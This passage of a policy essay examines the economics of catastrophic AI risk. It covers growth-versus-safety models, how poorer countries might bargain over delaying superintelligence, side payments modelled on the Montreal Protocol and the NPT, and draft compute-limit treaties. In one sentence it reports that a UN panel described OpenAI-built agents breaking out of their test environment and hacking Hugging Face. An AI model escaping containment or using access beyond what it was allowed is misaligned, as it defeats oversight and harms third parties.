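In their model, better technology raises consumption and can also make the world more dangerous. Society can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption. A poor society gives up little because its people need it badly. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and the future they could lose becomes more valuable, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then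 falls as countries develop.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let A be the level of technology, which starts at 1, and x the share of possible output that people consume. They give up the rest to reduce risk. Then

consumption = A × x

yearly risk = 0.1% × A × x²

Suppose gamma is 2, the value of the future stays fixed, and safety first becomes worth paying for when technology reaches 4.

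| Technology | Share of output given up for safety | Consumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | None | 4 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 75% | 8 | 0.2% |
| 256 | 94% | 16 | 0.1% |

The fall in risk depends on two assumptions. If gamma were 1, consumption would keep enough of its value that the risk would level off instead of falling. Giving up consumption also has to reduce risk more strongly than better technology raises it, which the square in the formula ensures.

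In this world, a society that stagnated at the first row would face a 0.1% risk every year until it died out. Faster growth lowers the total risk because people spend less time in the dangerous middle rows. The chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 53% if technology grows by 2% a year and 31% if it grows by 4%.

This result assumes that people start paying for safety as soon as it is worth it. In practice, they may need time to notice a danger, agree on rules and enforce them. The last column of the next table assumes that this takes 20 years, during which technology keeps advancing and nobody pays for safety.

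| Growth of technology | Total risk if people react at once | Total risk if people react after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 53% | 54% |
| 4% | 31% | 35% |
| 10% | 14% | 29% |
| 20% | 7% | 67% |
| 30% | 5% | Over 99% |

Speed still helps up to a point, but when technology grows by 20% or 30% a year, it becomes very dangerous before the rules catch up. Those are the growth rates that make transformative AI attractive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner recognise that policy failure is one way acceleration can backfire.

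Developing a technology may also be dangerous in itself. In the tables, risk depends on how many years people spend at each level of technology. If the risk instead comes from each new advance, moving faster doesn't reduce the number of dangerous steps, and hurrying may make each one more dangerous. Suppose that a new AI model carries a 5% risk of catastrophe after one year of testing and a 2% risk after two. If a company released ten models, the total risk would be about 40% at one release per year, but about 18% at one every two years.

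The source of the growth also matters. Wealth makes people buy more safety only if they have it before they face the danger. If superintelligence makes them rich, they must decide while they are still as poor as they are now how carefully to build it. Faster growth from vaccines, trade and existing AI tools can make them richer before they have to decide.

The safety argument is also hard to combine with the argument from poverty. It depends on people wanting much more protection once they are richer, so growth would remove a poor country's present willingness to gamble. At 6% growth, consumption doubles in 12 years, and a young woman who would accept a large risk today might well refuse it by the time her children finish school.

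## Bargaining between countries with unequal stakes

A poor country almost certainly can't build superintelligence, however willing it is to take the gamble. A few companies in the United States and China might build it, and every other country would share the danger. Poorer countries therefore have to bargain over a decision that others will make.

### Who can place the bet

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody restrained the rest, they estimate that the next contender would probably catch up in a couple of years.

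Jones suspects that the people who run the leading companies like risk more than the public does. In 2015, Sam Altman told a technology conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". According to SIEPR, he didn't appear to be joking, and he then announced that he had just funded the venture that became OpenAI.

A company can also keep building without liking the odds. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk's belief that superintelligence would arrive with or without him. If that is right, a developer who stops alone gives up the prize and hardly makes anyone safer. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls for the American government to help build tools for slowing AI down if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Some signatories would presumably accept a slower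 pace if their rivals had to as well.

The American government shows little interest in a global bargain. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, says that President Trump dismissed concerns about AI risk as a "hoax". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning the UN Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It also describes a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. The two leading countries can therefore make deals with each other, and poorer countries may have to accept the results.

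### What poorer countries' governments have asked for

In February 2026, India hosted the first global AI summit held in a developing country. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes the meeting as a decisive shift in focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

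The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) calls for affordable access to AI resources, so that every country can develop and use AI for its own citizens. It "takes note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter for spreading these resources. On safety, it recognises the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry, but it doesn't mention extinction, loss of control or any limit on the most powerful systems. The United States, China, Britain and Russia endorsed it alongside Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Rwanda, so the omission of catastrophic risks is little evidence of what poorer countries in particular think.

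Access was also a major theme in July, when the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for greater access for the billions of people whom AI has so far left out. He also wanted any future agreement to put safety first, especially children's safety.

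African strategies also emphasize development. A 2021 blueprint from Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, treats AI as a "new factor of production", and the African Union's 2024 continental strategy is mainly about development.

In September, delegations from 128 countries raised AI in the UN General Assembly. Four years earlier, five did. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the leading AI powers. The table separates what some of them wanted from what they said about danger or speed.

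| Government | What it wanted | On danger or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | AI for health care, education and farming | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" |
| Pakistan | A say for all countries, no monopoly | Takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but fears "gatekeeping" |
| Argentina | Tax incentives and limited liability for AI companies | Opposes regulating in advance |
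| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills, affordable access | None quoted |
| DR Congo | A fund to build poorer countries' capacity | None quoted |
| South Africa | An African role in writing the rules | None quoted |
| India | Each nation's right to develop its own models | None quoted |

These extracts are short, so a government with nothing in the last column may still worry about catastrophe. But asking for cheap access to AI, which existing models could largely provide, doesn't mean accepting a risk of extinction.

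Nigeria came closest to the position the hardship claim predicts. But its government described fear of AI as paranoia, so it probably thought the danger was small, which is different from accepting a large one. Its vice president also acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war. None of the governments said what probability of catastrophe it would tolerate.

Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports a speech to the UN Security Council in which Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that "the risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all". He wanted humans to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow, but he objected to a few countries or companies setting the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. On this view, a slowdown could be acceptable if poorer countries helped design it and kept access to the technology.

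The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). A small country can't test frontier models itself, so it needs information that doesn't depend on AI companies or the US or Chinese governments. In September, the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Barbados agreed to host the panel's second in-person meeting in November.

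### How much influence poorer countries have

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries outside the United States, China and Europe also matter for preventing an AI catastrophe, contrary to a common assumption. They point out that companies may train dangerous systems in data centres in countries such as India or Singapore, or hire workers there to rate a model's answers during training. Programmers in these countries could also further train a powerful model that its developer has released openly, perhaps making it more dangerous. Their governments could therefore demand risk assessments or withhold approval for the riskiest models.

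Better-off developing countries have most of this influence, and Singapore is one of the richest countries. A company that faces strict rules in Kenya can also hire its raters elsewhere. Minerals might give some poorer countries more leverage. At the UN, DR Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, and South Africa both linked their demands on AI to their mineral wealth.

Poorer countries have more influence when they act together. Abungu and colleagues describe how these countries changed the international rules on drug patents. A 1994 trade agreement required all members to protect patents for at least 20 years, which kept new medicines expensive while HIV was spreading through countries such as South Africa and Brazil. African governments and their allies demanded a special meeting, and the declaration that followed in 2001 confirmed that a government could let other manufacturers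 make a patented drug without the owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries without drug factories import the cheaper copies.

India had similar success in the 2015 climate talks. It was already the world's third-largest emitter, but it argued that it needed coal to lift people out of poverty and that rich countries should make the deepest cuts. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries should make absolute cuts in emissions, while developing countries are only encouraged to move towards them.

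In both cases, poorer countries won the right to do something the original rules would have restricted. Such exemptions would be dangerous in a treaty on superintelligence, because a single superintelligence built under one could kill everyone, whereas a country that burns extra coal adds a little to global warming. Poorer countries could reasonably pay less than rich ones or receive more help, but they would have to obey the same ban.

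Abungu and colleagues worry that poorer countries will instead come to believe that highly capable AI is crucial for their development. These countries might then support weaker international rules, or relax their own privacy and labour laws to attract AI companies. To prevent this, Abungu and colleagues want to inform officials about the dangers and include them in negotiations from the start. They argue that countries that have to fight to be included will distrust any proposal the negotiations produce.

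Poorer countries also have reasons of their own to be cautious. In a later paper, Abungu and four co-authors argue that AI's harms would be worse where institutions are weak and armed conflict is common. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017, and more capable AI could make such conflicts deadlier. A government can care about these dangers even if it thinks extinction is unlikely.

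### A bargain over when to launch

Suppose the world can launch superintelligence now with a 20% risk of extinction, or wait ten years and launch with a 5% risk. Everyone alive has exactly 40 years left unless a catastrophe comes first. Success multiplies each person's present consumption by 50, which under logarithmic utility raises the value of a year of the average American's life from 6 to 9.9.

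If the launch happens now, the average American has an 80% chance of 40 very good years, with an expected value of

0.80 × 40 × 9.9 = 317

If it happens in ten years, she has ten ordinary years and then a 95% chance of 30 very good ones:

10 × 6 + 0.95 × 30 × 9.9 = 342

She should therefore prefer to wait. For a woman who lives on about $800 a year, a fiftieth of American consumption, each year is worth only 2.1 now and 6 after a successful launch. Launching now is worth 192.0 to her and waiting is worth 191.9, so she is almost indifferent.

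If somebody doubled her consumption during the ten-year wait, waiting would be worth 199 and she too would prefer to wait. The table also covers the case where success would bring everyone to the same final level, 50 times today's American average.

| Person | Launch now | Wait ten years | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US average | 317 | 342 | Waiting |
| A fiftieth, own consumption rises 50-fold | 192.0 | 191.9 | Almost indifferent |
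| The same, consumption doubled during the wait | 192 | 199 | Waiting |
| A fiftieth, everyone reaches the same final level | 317 | 303 | Launching |
| The same, consumption doubled during the wait | 317 | 310 | Launching |
| The same, consumption quadrupled during the wait | 317 | 317 | Almost indifferent |

With a larger prize ahead, the poorer woman loses more by waiting, so it takes about a fourfold rise in consumption to persuade her.

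A side payment is a transfer that makes a party willing to join an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Doubling the consumption of the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day would cost about $640 billion a year at $800 each, or just over half a percent of world output. Quadrupling it would cost about $1.9 trillion. In the model, rich people could easily afford this. The average American would still prefer to wait even if it meant giving up half her consumption for all ten years.

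With these risks and dates, anyone whose break-even risk for a single, now-or-never gamble is below 65% should wait. The poorer woman's break-even risk is 65% only because her life has a low value on Jones's curve. The survey of poor adults in Ghana and Kenya implied break-even risks of 42–50%, so by their own answers the respondents should prefer to wait even without being paid to.

Other assumptions make the bargain harder. If ten years of research lowered the risk only to 10%, the average American would still wait, but the poorer woman's consumption would have to rise about two and a half times during the wait for her to agree. If the risk fell only to 15%, both would prefer to launch now. If the risk fell to 5%, as before, but the discount rate were 3%, the American would wait and the poorer woman would need more than a threefold rise. The calculation also leaves out patients in both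 countries who would die during the wait. Payments could not compensate them for missing cures that might have saved them.

Some of the increase in consumption could come from AI that already exists. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next decade under the right conditions. That would be enough to settle the choice for someone who was almost indifferent, but not for someone who expected to reach the same final level of consumption as an American.

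For a rich country to pay a poor one to delay superintelligence, the rich country must want to wait and the poor one must be able to spoil the agreement. Few of the poorest countries could build superintelligence or host the computers for it, so a purely self-interested rich country might not pay them anything. It would have more reason to pay India, which could more plausibly do either. If the American and Chinese governments wanted to launch immediately, poor countries that wanted to wait could not afford to pay them to stop.

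### How earlier treaties persuaded countries to join

Governments have used side payments before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first because replacing these chemicals in refrigerators and factories would be expensive. In 1990, the treaty's members set up a fund, financed by rich countries, to cover the extra cost. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years.

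Besides the money, developing countries got about ten more years than rich ones to make the cuts, and they hold as many seats as rich countries on the committee that runs the fund. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so countries that refused to join would lose some of that trade.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, relied more on promises. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, they could share in peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries with weapons promised to negotiate disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, but Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining and North Korea did so after leaving. They think that the treaty kept the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, but that even one such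 failure would be unacceptable with superintelligence.

| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What poorer countries gave up | Cheap but harmful chemicals | Nuclear weapons |
| What they received | Money for the extra cost, and more time | Access to peaceful technology, and a promise of disarmament |
| When they received it | While they made the change | Partly in an indefinite future |

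The Montreal fund is the better model for a waiting period, because it paid countries while they complied. But its task was easier. Safer chemicals were available, so engineers could calculate what a switch would cost each factory, whereas nobody can calculate what a country loses by going ten years without superintelligence. Doubling the consumption of 800 million people would also cost roughly ten thousand times the fund's first yearly budget. A payment just large enough to persuade their governments to sign could be far smaller, but it might never reach the people who were waiting.

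Access to peaceful technology would be harder to offer with AI than with nuclear power. A power station can run on uranium that isn't suitable for a bomb, but the same chips that serve a hospital can also train a dangerous model. Any country that received these chips would probably have to accept inspectors too.

### What proposed limits on AI offer other countries

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is among the most detailed proposals for stopping superintelligence. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owns more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so most people and small businesses would never reach the limit. The restrictions could last for decades, but people could keep using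 today's models and building specialised AI, such as self-driving cars.

Countries outside the race would gain protection from a superintelligence they could not stop on their own. The draft also suggests offering them security and access to AI infrastructure to encourage them to join. Non-members would be unable to buy AI chips and could face economic sanctions.

The proposal's main weakness for poorer countries is that they would have little control. Policy would be set by an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. Other powerful countries might join later. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic, and say that a small council can respond quickly when the technology changes. But it would also let two countries set the pace for everyone, which is exactly what Dar warned against.

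The limit on training would conflict with India's demand to develop its own models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training China's DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted amount of computing. Under the treaty, China could keep using that model, but India could not train one as large. India could still benefit from the deal if it had secure access to existing models on the same terms as everybody else. If an American or Chinese company could cut off that access during a trade dispute, the treaty would keep India behind the United States and China.

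Other proposals are milder. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want developers to test models before release, outsiders to evaluate them, and governments to explore an international institution. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that 21 countries and the European Commission support the appeal. Poorer countries would give up much less under testing than under a ban, so they would need less compensation. But testing could protect them only if someone had the power to stop a model that failed.

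China is making its own offer through its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills. Pakistan is a founding member, and Dar praised the organisation for promoting AI "for good, and for all". Competition between rich countries for support could help poorer ones, much as it did during the Cold War. It could also weaken safety rules if each side offered chips and models to any country willing to overlook the other side's concerns.

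### Whether promises of later benefits are credible

A rich country might ask poorer ones to wait in exchange for a promised share of the wealth that superintelligence eventually brings, rather than paying them now. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" at the UN in 2026, along with an international hub to ensure every country gets AI's basic benefits. Researchers at Oxford suggested in 2020 that AI companies sign a "windfall clause", a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Making that promise costs a company little today, because it will probably never earn so much.

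Such a promise could be worth more than a payment now. Suppose the woman on $800 a year has only an even chance of sharing in the gains from superintelligence, whenever it arrives, and otherwise stays as poor as she is. Even without a guarantee, she values waiting at 136 and not waiting at 129, because her uncertain share gives her less reason to hurry. A guarantee that she would share in the gains after the wait would raise the value of waiting to 192. That improvement is about eight times as large as the one from doubling her consumption for ten years.

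But she would have to believe the guarantee. The countries with nuclear weapons still have them more than 50 years after promising to negotiate disarmament. Rich countries pledged in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and first reached that sum in 2022. In both cases, the governments still needed something from one another. A country that controlled superintelligence might no longer need a poor country's workers, minerals or votes, and no court could force it to pay.

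Some arrangements would depend less on gratitude. Rich countries could pay into a fund throughout the waiting period, and poorer countries could leave the treaty if the money stopped. Poorer countries could also host some of the monitored computing facilities and hold seats on the council that decides when the wait is over. A superintelligent system might make even these safeguards useless after a launch, so poorer countries would do best to collect as much as they can beforehand. Someone living on $800 a year would benefit from another $800 now, whatever happened after the launch.
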